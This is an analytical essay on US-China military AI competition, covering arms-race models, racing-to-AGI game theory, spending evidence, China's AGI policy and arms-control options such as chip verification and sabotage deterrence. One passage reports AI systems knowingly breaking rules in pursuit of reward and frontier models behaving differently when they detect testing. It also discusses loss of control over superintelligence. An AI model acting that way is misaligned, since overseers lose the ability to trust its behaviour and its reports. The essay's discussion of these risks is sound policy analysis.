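A Chinese planner can see fairly well how the US is fielding narrow AI. Hegseth's public memo shows how fast the Pentagon wants to move, and Maven's part in the Iran campaign showed that US forces will use AI in war. The planner can see much less of any research towards AGI. Satellite pictures show how big a data centre is and roughly how much power it draws, but not whether its chips are running an existing model to draft emails or training a new one.

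The objection to the two-track policy is that fielding narrow AI while researching AGI in secret alarms rivals more than either does alone. Fielding narrow AI suggests to a rival's planners that the United States would use AGI soon after getting it, while the secrecy leaves them guessing how soon that might be.

A cautious planner will plan for the worst even when it is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new American data centre will produce a decisive military system. China would lose 100 if it ignored the data centre and the system appeared, and it would spend 5 to match the data centre whether or not the system appeared. The expected loss from ignoring it is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is more than 5, so a Chinese planner recommends matching it despite being 90 percent sure that it is harmless. The recommendation would be the same at any probability above 5 percent. When China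 then builds its own data centre, an American planner faces the same calculation.

Running both tracks would do less to speed up an arms race if Chinese planners would be just as worried anyway. American companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI, and they spend far more on it than the Pentagon is likely to. A small programme of published research on making AI reliable would add little to that worry. A national project like the one a congressional commission recommended in 2024 would add much more, because Beijing would conclude that the US government wanted AGI for security reasons and meant to control it.

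### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and pacifist who also pioneered mathematical weather forecasting, turned the idea of an arms race into equations. In the simplest version, each state adjusts its effort every year like this:

change in effort = k × rival's effort − a × own effort + g

Here k is how strongly a state reacts to its rival, and the drag, a, is how much the burden of its existing effort holds it back. The constant g covers everything that would make the state arm even against an unarmed rival, such as ambition, old grievances or industry lobbying.

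If the two states are identical, effort stops changing when the pressure to arm equals the drag:

k × effort + g = a × effort, so effort = g ÷ (a − k)

With g = 1 and a = 0.5, the results are:

| Reaction to the rival (k) | Calculation | Where each state's effort settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 ÷ 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1 ÷ 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 ÷ 0 | No limit |

Raising k by a third, from 0.3 to 0.4, doubles the effort from 5 to 10, while raising g by a third increases it only to about 6.7. At k = 0.5, the reaction cancels the drag, and if both states start with equal effort, each adds 1 every year indefinitely. Above 0.5, the yearly increases also grow.

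The model also quantifies Jervis's point about defence. At k = 0.3, a state eventually responds to 10 extra units of its rival's effort with 6 of its own, because 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. The rival responds to those 6 with 3.6, and the responses continue to shrink toward zero. As k approaches a, each response gets closer in size to the increase that provoked it.

Several features of a two-track policy could raise k. A rival that can't see AGI research may respond to the largest programme it can imagine. If it also believes that the first country to reach AGI will gain a lasting lead, it can't risk falling even slightly behind. If both tracks use the same chips and buildings, the rival may count spending on office software as spending on AGI.

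Dual use may also reduce the drag, a. Finance ministers eventually object to buying more missiles because missiles earn nothing, whereas a government that builds a data centre can expect some civil benefit from it. If dual use lowers a from 0.5 to 0.4 while k stays at 0.3, effort again doubles to 10, even though neither state has become more afraid of the other.

A state also can't avoid the extra effort by keeping its own k unchanged. If China's k rises to 0.4 and America's stays at 0.3, Chinese effort settles at about 6.9 and American effort at about 6.2, both up from 5.

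Jervis thought Richardson's theory fitted the years before 1914 well, but Richardson said that his equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think. The theory also leaves out much that matters for AI. Companies do most AI development, and they respond to customers and to one another as well as to foreign armies. Effort can grow without limit in the model, but in practice chips and electricity would run short. The model has only two states, whereas India would watch how China replied to the United States, and Pakistan would watch India. It has no end point that one state could reach first, and its total for effort doesn't show how likely war is.

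The model's most disputed omission is that k, the strength of a state's reaction to its rival, could be negative. As long as k is positive, a state that cuts back always leads its rival to cut back too. People who favour strength believe some rivals react the opposite way, and might push harder if they saw a chance to win and give up if they didn't. Nobody has measured k for AI, so the model shows how much the reaction matters but not how large it is.

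### Racing and safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) describes a race with a finishing line, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster in which everyone loses everything.

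How much safety a team gives up depends on how much it minds losing. Suppose two teams know each other's skill, which ranges from 0 to 1, and each thinks a rival's safe success would be as bad as a disaster. The trailing team would then rather win with almost no safety than lose. To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety level no higher than its lead in skill. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses a level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. The average lead between two such teams is a third, so the average chance of disaster is about 67 percent.

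If the teams are only half as hostile, a leader with the same lead of 0.2 can choose a safety level of 0.4, because the trailing team no longer gains by winning recklessly. Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. With five fully hostile teams, the average gap between the top two shrinks to 1/6, and the risk rises to about 83 percent.

Information can increase the danger. If the two hostile teams know neither their own skill nor each other's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. This is a weak argument for secrecy between countries, because a government usually knows something about its own programme. In this example, that knowledge alone raises the average risk to 67 percent, and learning about the rival does not raise it further.

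A military AGI laboratory could make a race to build AGI worse by adding another team. It could perhaps also make the race more hostile, because a government that loses may fear for its survival, while a company that loses to a foreign company loses sales. If the long-term track only prepares for AGI, the military doesn't enter the race.

The model assumes that making AI safer always slows development, which is too simple. An army can't use a planning system that ignores its instructions, so some work on making AI follow orders also makes it more useful. The model also assumes that the teams can't negotiate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) continues this line of work with its own mathematical model and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

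### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to AGI would be dangerous for the United States because a rival might overtake it, the race might lead to war, or people might lose control of the AI that wins.

At most one country can win the race, and if the United States races, it might provoke a rival that would otherwise have moved more slowly. The race could also lead to war. Faster automation leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength and expect to win a war. And a country that thought it was about to fall permanently behind might attack while it still could.

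Rendall and colleagues are fairly cautious about this last possibility. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely risky. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it had clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

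Losing control of the AI is a danger that earlier arms races lacked. Developers can build AGI faster if they pay less attention to safety, and a race leaves less time and money for checking whether it is safe. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Frontier models can also often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. Officials who would accept almost any risk to avoid losing to a rival might go ahead despite these dangers.

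In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned this into an argument for racing. He wrote that a country with a "healthy lead" could use part of it for safety and then negotiate international rules from a strong position. *Racing to the Precipice* supports the first step, since a leader in its model with a lead of 0.8 can choose a safety level of 0.8. But the model's leader doesn't have to compete for its lead, and it always uses all of it for safety.

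Rendall and colleagues doubt that a real government would be so fortunate or so careful. China might attack before the United States finished, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would do what people want. Hegseth's memo supports their view, since in it he ranks slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". But the memo was about current systems, and officials might become more careful with an AI that frightened them.

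They also suggest that countries could make everyone safer without a treaty by sharing what they learn about keeping control of a superintelligence. No country benefits if a rival loses control of one, so each has a reason to share. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A military could likewise share some of its AI safety research, though it would have to be sure that the findings didn't also make a rival's weapons more effective.

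Most of this argument applies to building AGI, but automation on the near-term track can also put pressure on decisions in a crisis. Neither danger gives much reason to avoid software that predicts when an aircraft part will fail.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a race to superintelligence using the assumptions behind the case for one. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states understand this and care most about survival, because otherwise a rival would have no reason to race.

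If both assumptions are true, other nuclear powers would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it. The United States could avoid this if rivals hadn't noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no need to race them. It could keep the project secret, but that would be very hard at such a scale. Rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be dangerously close. Good security would stop spies from stealing the research and erasing the lead, but it would also give rivals more reason to attack.

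If the assumption of a decisive advantage is right, loss of control is also more likely. AI that improved slowly would give rivals time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive lead probably requires very rapid improvement. Rapid improvement would also leave people the least time to learn how to control an AI that could defeat any army.

Finally, the few officials or executives who controlled a superintelligence would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and could use it to overthrow their own democracy.

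Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Hunters who work together catch a stag, but anyone who expects the others to run off after a rabbit should do the same. A prisoner's dilemma is worse, because each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps these last two figures if one reads it in the usual way, but the text makes the intended order clear.)

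Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. The expected results are:

hold back: 10p

race: 2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

Holding back is better if 10p is greater than 1 + p, which means p must be above 1/9, or about 11 percent. A country could be almost 90 percent sure that its rival was cheating and still do better by keeping its promise. That is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

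The result depends a lot on the value assigned to winning alone. If that value is 9 instead of 2, holding back is the better choice only when the rival is more likely than not to hold back too. If it is 11, racing is always better and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A president who believed that America could win safely and would use its power well might choose 11, and no theorem can prove that choice wrong. The case for a low number is based on the dangers of war, lost control and dictatorship, so the disagreement is mostly about how likely those are.

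Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing would be rational. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it otherwise. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. But the 20 percent depends partly on what the United States does. If American restraint reduced it to 5 percent, for example because China was mainly afraid of America, holding back would be safer.

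Their most hopeful claim is about inspection. Using Vaynman and Volpe's framework, they agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. But they think that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish, because it would need the very largest data centres, and that nobody would have integrated superintelligence into the economy before it existed.

This is plausible for a secret campus in the desert, but much less so for a company that trains its next model in the same buildings that serve its customers. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspection would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed fewer chips. They suggest keeping the computers that train a superintelligence away from those that run the military's AI, so that inspectors could visit one without learning about the other. Supporters of two tracks can use this to argue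 for separate sites as well as separate budgets.

The trap applies only to people who accept its assumptions. Someone who expects AGI to spread gradually and give no country a decisive advantage can consistently support a modest research programme, but can't justify it by fear of a decisive Chinese lead. Katzke and Futerman say that the United States can keep a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, which leaves room for most of the near-term track.

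### What happens if one side holds back

Restraint can also be dangerous. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country was strong enough to survive even if the Soviet Union got one first. Supporters answered that catastrophe would be "all but certain" in that case. President Truman sided with the supporters in January 1950. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have gone ahead anyway and taken American restraint for a trick or weakness.

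Jervis uses the American debate to show how much depends on the harm a state would suffer if exploited. A state that can survive a rival's cheating has time to wait and see. For the United States, having that time depends on whether latecomers to AGI could catch up as quickly as DeepSeek did with reasoning models. American restraint would be less drastic than it sounds, because American companies would continue their AGI research even if the Pentagon did none.

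Officials can also exaggerate the danger of restraint by leaving out an option. In 1903 a British army memo compared what would happen if only Britain built a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan, if only Russia did, and if both did. It concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that the memo never considered the possibility that neither would. Supporters of AGI research who say that China will race regardless need to show that they have considered the case in which neither side races.

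Military strength may also deter aggression. After the First World War, Britain and France thought the war had been an avoidable mistake and expected defence to have the advantage in the next one, so they were slow to react to German rearmament. This would have been a good policy towards a country content with its borders, but it failed against Hitler. Whether a state should arm or reassure its rival depends on whether that rival is aggressive or frightened, and with a technology like AI, it is hard to tell which from what the rival builds.

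Deterrence is a better argument for the near-term track than for AGI research, because China can see uncrewed boats in the Pacific but can't be deterred by research it doesn't know about. If the United States announced that it was close to AGI, a rival might be deterred, but it might also speed up its own research, steal the American research or try to sabotage it.

A separate, slow track may be more reassuring than the likely alternatives. A government with no long-term programme may respond to an alarming foreign breakthrough by starting a crash programme, with little time for safety or diplomacy. A small team that has studied AGI for years might prevent this by telling ministers which claims to believe. It could also publish its budget and much of its safety work. In Richardson's terms, a rival that could see how small the programme was would probably have a lower k.

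A long timeline for general intelligence reassures rivals only if the programme would be hard to speed up. Webster's marathoners might secure permits and a power line for a giant government data-centre campus before committing to build it. This looks prudent at home because it delays an expensive decision, but to a Chinese planner it would look like preparation for a crash programme that could begin at any time.

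## Is such a race under way, and can it be limited?

China and the United States are both putting more AI into their armed forces. This is an arms race only if each is buying more than it otherwise would because of what the other is doing. Both may instead be buying AI because it has become cheap and useful. In Richardson's terms, the fourth premise depends on how much of the growth comes from k, the reaction to a rival, and how much from g, which covers everything else.

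If one side were reacting to its rival, its officials might raise a budget soon after learning of the rival's programme and give that as the reason, or its spending might grow fastest on whatever the rival had just shown it could do. The best evidence would be one side slowing down after the other did, but neither has slowed down yet.

### The spending test

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) applied a test for arms races that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. The test requires that two or more countries of roughly comparable strength increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because they are competing with each other. Military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race it grows by more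 than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 to 25 percent.

Scharre thought the United States and China were close enough rivals for an arms race but were not spending enough on military AI. Analysts at Bloomberg had found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or 0.7 percent of the total. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre put the share at about 1 percent and said the competition was still "clearly not an arms race". He called it an adoption competition. He said American and Chinese laboratories were perhaps six to twelve months apart, but the US military was five to ten years behind the laboratories, so it hardly mattered which country's laboratory was ahead.

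That last point has quickly become outdated. If the Pentagon comes close to its 30-day target for adopting new commercial models, a six-month lead in research could give military headquarters a lead of the same length, and armed forces will have more reason to care who is ahead in research.

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, 242 times the $225.9 million it had received the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Much of the money would pay for airframes and motors, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Scharre's 1 percent. But the whole defence request was $1.5 trillion, 42 percent more than the existing budget, and that increase is far above Wallace's threshold.

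Congress hasn't agreed to it. Most of the drone money depended on a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) explained. On November 23 Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the defence budget, said Congress was "out of time" to pass one. Coons expected a final total closer to $1 trillion, Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons*. The existing budget is about:

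$1.5 trillion ÷ 1.42 ≈ $1.06 trillion

A total of $1 trillion would therefore mean no growth. China's announced defence budget has grown by about 7 percent a year since 2022, which is faster than normal but below the threshold, though China probably spends more than it announces. On this evidence, neither country meets Wallace's test.

However, the test could miss a race within a flat budget. Emil Michael said in June that if the reconciliation bill failed, the Pentagon would consider how many "exquisite weapons" to give up for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Total spending might then stay the same while spending on autonomy multiplied.

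American officials have named rivals as the reason. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, the drone programme that the new group replaced, and said it would counter China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. The Senate Appropriations Committee cited the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to justify its 2027 bill, which adds money for drones. These statements are evidence of a reaction, but they are not conclusive, because officials who want money have good reason to mention a rival, and the war in Ukraine would have made drones attractive anyway.

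### Harm without an arms race

Competition can make armed forces careless even if there is no arms race. Scharre's main worry in 2021 was that they would cut back on testing because they believed they were in a race. Schedule pressure led to such cuts on the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, which suggests that testing can be cut even without a foreign rival. Fear of China would add to the pressures that military programmes already face.

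Scharre also described an "arms race in speed". If one side lets machines make decisions faster than people can, the other may feel it has to do the same, and both could end up with less control and no advantage. This might cost very little, because changing a software setting can be enough, so a test based on spending wouldn't detect it. Scharre still favours fast adoption, and in March 2026 praised the Pentagon's emphasis on speed, but added that its processes for making sure AI works would "need to catch up".

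### What rivals learn from smaller wars

Fielding AI in a war may speed up competition by showing others what works. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, and that this feeds an arms race among great powers that could make war between them more likely. They admit these two steps are "not equally secure". There is strong evidence that the technology develops and spreads faster, but the direction and size of the effect on great powers are disputed.

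Most of the strong evidence of a race comes from Ukraine. Ukraine's Avengers software finds about 12,000 Russian targets a week in drone video, and Russia's Lancet drones carry Nvidia modules that recognise targets in the last part of the flight. Both sides now develop new versions in months instead of years. China supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Iran has used lessons from Ukraine to improve the drones it gives to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

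All this shows that countries copy what works and help their partners, which they might do without any arms race. If China and the United States were reacting to each other, it would show in what each bought after the other's successes. CSET has studied thousands of the Chinese military's purchasing requests, but they date from 2023 and 2024, before the Iran campaign. Janes reports that China's five-year plan of March 2026 gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies heavily on AI and autonomous systems. But the previous plan, from 2021, already had a similar goal. The Chinese military's purchasing requests since the Iran campaign would be much better evidence.

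The case that an arms race would lead to war is weaker still. Kempkey and colleagues share the usual worries about first strikes and rushed decisions, and add that arms races have led to war more often when the countries were already rivals. But cheap drones have made massed tank attacks in Ukraine ruinously expensive, which suggests that AI may favour defence. Kempkey and colleagues also accept that some countries may be modernising in parallel rather than racing. They conclude that arms-race dynamics will probably intensify but that the added risk of a great-power war is "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest".

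Supporters of the near-term track can reply that Russia and Ukraine are already demonstrating this, so American fielding adds little. That reply is fair for small attack drones but less convincing for Maven, because neither side in Ukraine has shown what AI-assisted targeting can do in an air campaign the size of Epic Fury.

### Is China trying to build AGI?

China's government talks much less about AGI than American companies do. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, the country's most comprehensive AI blueprint, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The following month, The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* called the story of a US-China race to AGI "powerful, yet misleading".

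The five-year plan of March 2026 went a little further by committing China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* identifies this as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, but ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that this reading no longer works because the plan distinguishes AGI from general-purpose models.

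China's commitment to AGI in its 15th Five-Year Plan is still small. It takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, as the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, many of the plan's passages on AI repeat the AI+ Initiative almost word for word, so Beijing's focus still seems to be on nearer-term uses.

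Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* gives a different account. Local governments started AGI pilot projects in 2020, and by April 2025 Shanghai had an official list of AGI subfields. That month Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The article calls this a "dual-track approach", in which wide adoption and frontier research support each other. If that is right, China is already doing as a country much of what the two-track argument recommends for a military. The local projects began two years before ChatGPT, so at least some of China's interest in AGI is not a reaction to the recent American push.

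Spending is clearer evidence than the documents of whether a race is under way. In the United States, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. China's Zhipu AI, whose leaders openly want to build AGI, has raised about $2 billion in total, including its stock-market listing. Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as Transformer notes, and a state AGI project would probably need that. Meanwhile, DeepSeek's models have spread to 260 Chinese hospitals, according to *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026).

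Low spending might reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of interest. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee that Chinese developers concentrate on efficiency and adoption partly because their access to computing power and capital is limited, though Chan also cited Beijing's priorities as a reason. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip. If Chinese companies get large numbers of H200s and use most of them to train much bigger models, that would suggest the chip shortage had been holding them back.

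Supporters of military AGI research often say that China will race whatever the United States does. The public record supports this claim much better for AI adoption than for AGI. In 2025 Webster found little public evidence that the Chinese state saw an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat, and half a sentence in a plan changes that assessment only slightly. China could have a secret programme. But if it doesn't, a Pentagon project to build AGI might start a race between governments, whereas the race so far has mostly been between American companies.

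### Who promotes the idea of a race

Some of those companies have promoted the idea of a race with China for years. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in government funding to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "must win the AI war". Wang had also told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In a 2022 comparison, Nurkin and Konaev had put the two countries' military AI spending at roughly the same level.

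The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. These figures count less than Bloomberg's estimate did, but they show how fast the request grew:

(1.8 ÷ 0.8)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 31 percent a year

That looks like an arms race, but whether it is one depends on the cause. Wallace's definition excludes growth that comes from domestic forces, such as lobbying by companies that sell to the Pentagon. Nobody knows how much of the 31 percent came from lobbying, from fear of China or from AI getting much better.

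The lobbying doesn't show that there is no race, because a company can profit from a true story. Lobbying may even help create a race. In July 2025 the White House published an AI action plan whose first line described the United States as being in a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

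Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, objects to the action plan's picture of one race with one winner. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he argues that the United States and China are competing in several areas and that each may lead in some of them. American companies have the best models and about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, compared with about 10 percent for Chinese companies. China may do better at selling cheap models abroad and putting AI into factories and machines. Kahl expects neither side to win outright. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further, arguing that the competition isn't a race and isn't worth pursuing.

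Kahl's argument weakens the case for a crash programme, since a country can't win a contest that has no finishing line, but it doesn't rule out an arms race. The superpowers' nuclear build-up had no finishing line either, and each side still reacted to the other for decades. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre themselves describe at least five races with China, including one to integrate AI into national security organisations, which is the near-term track.

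### The missile gap

Governments have raced before to catch up with rivals who were not actually ahead. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans believed it was far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1958 US intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within about three years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, American satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, and US intelligence estimated that it had between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, and the United States had been ahead throughout.

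Correcting the mistake did not stop the build-up. The United States went on to deploy 1,054 intercontinental missiles, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had around 1,600. The false gap had helped to create missile programmes, but it is hard to know how much it contributed to the build-up. Kennedy's officials knew by the end of 1961 that the gap didn't exist, but the air force and many in Congress still wanted a large force, and some White House advisers who thought a smaller one would do lost the argument.

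A false belief that a rival leads in AGI could take longer to disprove. Webster mentions that China may be considering an AGI data-centre campus at its huge new military complex near Beijing. American analysts can watch the complex being built and still not know whether China is considering such a campus.

After overestimating the Soviet missile force during the missile gap scare, American intelligence underestimated in the mid-1960s how many missiles the Soviets would build. Officials who now see little sign of a Chinese AGI programme should remember both mistakes.

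### What each limit would cover

Nobody can be sure how strongly the two countries are reacting to each other, so a government that wants to keep narrow military AI and general intelligence on separate timelines has good reason to look for ways to limit the reaction. The main proposals for doing so differ in what outsiders could check.

| Measure | What others could check | Who has agreed | How dual use weakens it |
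|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-building steps | Published policies, advance notices, behaviour at sea | Dozens of countries, including Britain, have endorsed a US declaration of 2023 on responsible military use; China and India have not | Companies own much of the relevant information and may refuse to share it |
| Human control of nuclear decisions | Almost nothing | The United States, Britain and France in 2022; the United States and China in 2024 | The model that summarises office reports can also summarise warnings of an attack |
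| Limits on autonomous weapons | Some behaviour in battle, after the event | No binding treaty, despite talks at the UN since 2014 | A software update can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one |
| Verification through computing power | Chips, data centres and records of training | Nobody | The same chips train new models and run old ones |
| Threatened sabotage | A rival's projects, by spying | It needs no agreement | An attack on AGI research could also cut off hospitals and businesses |

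### Rules for conduct

Confidence-building measures aim to reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting what anyone owns. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that they may be more realistic than such limits while governments are still working out what they want from military AI. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships from harassing or colliding with each other. China and the United States could agree on similar rules for uncrewed boats, including how they signal and how close they may come to a crewed ship. Scharre worries about this kind of accident in the South China Sea, though he doubts that one collision would start a war.

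Such rules would suit the near-term track well, because a captain can see whether the other side's boats obey them without inspecting any software. They would do almost nothing about AGI. They also need governments that want to talk, and interest seems to be falling. China and the United States both endorsed the statement from the first international summit on military AI in 2023. Only the United States endorsed the next one, in 2024, and neither country endorsed the one in February 2026. However, Transformer cites a 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI.

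Of the subjects discussed here, the American and Chinese presidents have agreed only on human control of nuclear decisions. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This is compatible with a two-track programme, since it rules out neither drones nor AGI research. But it is only a statement, with no inspections, and it covers only the decision to use the weapons.

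Much can go wrong before that decision. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Rodriguez recounts that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, treated the report as a false alarm because he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles. A different officer might have believed the warning. In the same decade the Soviets built a system called VRYAN to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. A person would still have made the final choice, but with bad information, because the KGB judged its officers by how much information they sent in and they responded by sending bogus reports.

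Fielding narrow AI now makes this more pressing. The Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors and weapons, in which Maven is now central, includes links to nuclear command and communications. A stronger pledge would therefore cover the systems that warn and advise leaders as well as the order to fire. Other countries could not easily verify compliance, but the pledge would give each government's own testers a clear rule to enforce.

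Limits on autonomous weapons would restrict the fielding of narrow AI more directly. In December 2023, 152 countries voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which called for further study. The United States and Britain supported it, China abstained, and India and Russia voted against. Scharre thinks a complete ban is unrealistic because armed forces have strong reasons to want these weapons.

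Even a narrow ban would be hard to enforce. The Nvidia modules in Russia's Lancet drones are commercial products also used in robots. An investigator who found one in the wreckage would know that the drone could have recognised a target, but not whether a person had chosen that target. A ban might still work for some uses. If two countries agreed not to let uncrewed boats fire on crewed ships without a human order, a violation would at least be obvious enough to investigate.

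### Counting chips

Verification through computing power is the only cooperative proposal that deals directly with AGI. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, so inspectors could in principle track where the chips are. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, described how inspectors could also check what the chips had been used for. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep records of the training, and inspectors could rerun small parts of it to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. If the chips had done more work than the records explained, the developer might be hiding a training run.

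Nuclear inspectors have solved comparable problems. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. AI has no equivalent measurement. Chip records might show that someone had trained a very large model, but there is no generally accepted test for whether it is dangerous.

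Agreeing on a limit would be difficult even if inspection worked. American companies hold seven times as much computing power as Chinese ones, so a freeze would preserve the American lead, and China would probably refuse. Equal limits would require the United States to give up most of its advantage. Any limit would also need frequent revision, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer chips.

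Chips are nevertheless a better thing to count than electricity. China's annual demand for electricity grew by about 600 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to Klaassen and McDonald. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses 8.76, so the new supply could have powered:

600 ÷ 8.76 ≈ 68 such data centres

A country that adds this much power in a year could hide a large AI project among its factories. A purchase of several hundred thousand advanced chips would be harder to hide, at least until the country could make them itself.

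A two-track programme would complicate this, since the fingerprints would come from the same machines that run secret planning tools. To keep this option open, a military would have to run its own work on separate computers from the start, as Katzke and Futerman recommend.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to discourage an AGI race without a treaty. If one country made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by spying and secretly corrupting the training, go on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter any country from trying. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction", and believe that something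 like it already exists. The paper appeared only six weeks after Wang's newspaper advertisement, but it warns that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke such attacks.

There is some evidence that sabotage can work without starting a war. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly created, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Iran did not retaliate with force. But it replaced the machines within months, and it was much weaker than China or the United States.

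The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas a country considering sabotage would have to judge an unfinished project from the outside. It might act too early and attack an ordinary company over a product that was never going to be dangerous, or wait for proof and find that the AI could defend itself. Destroying a data centre would also leave the researchers' knowledge intact, and a copy of the model would probably survive elsewhere.

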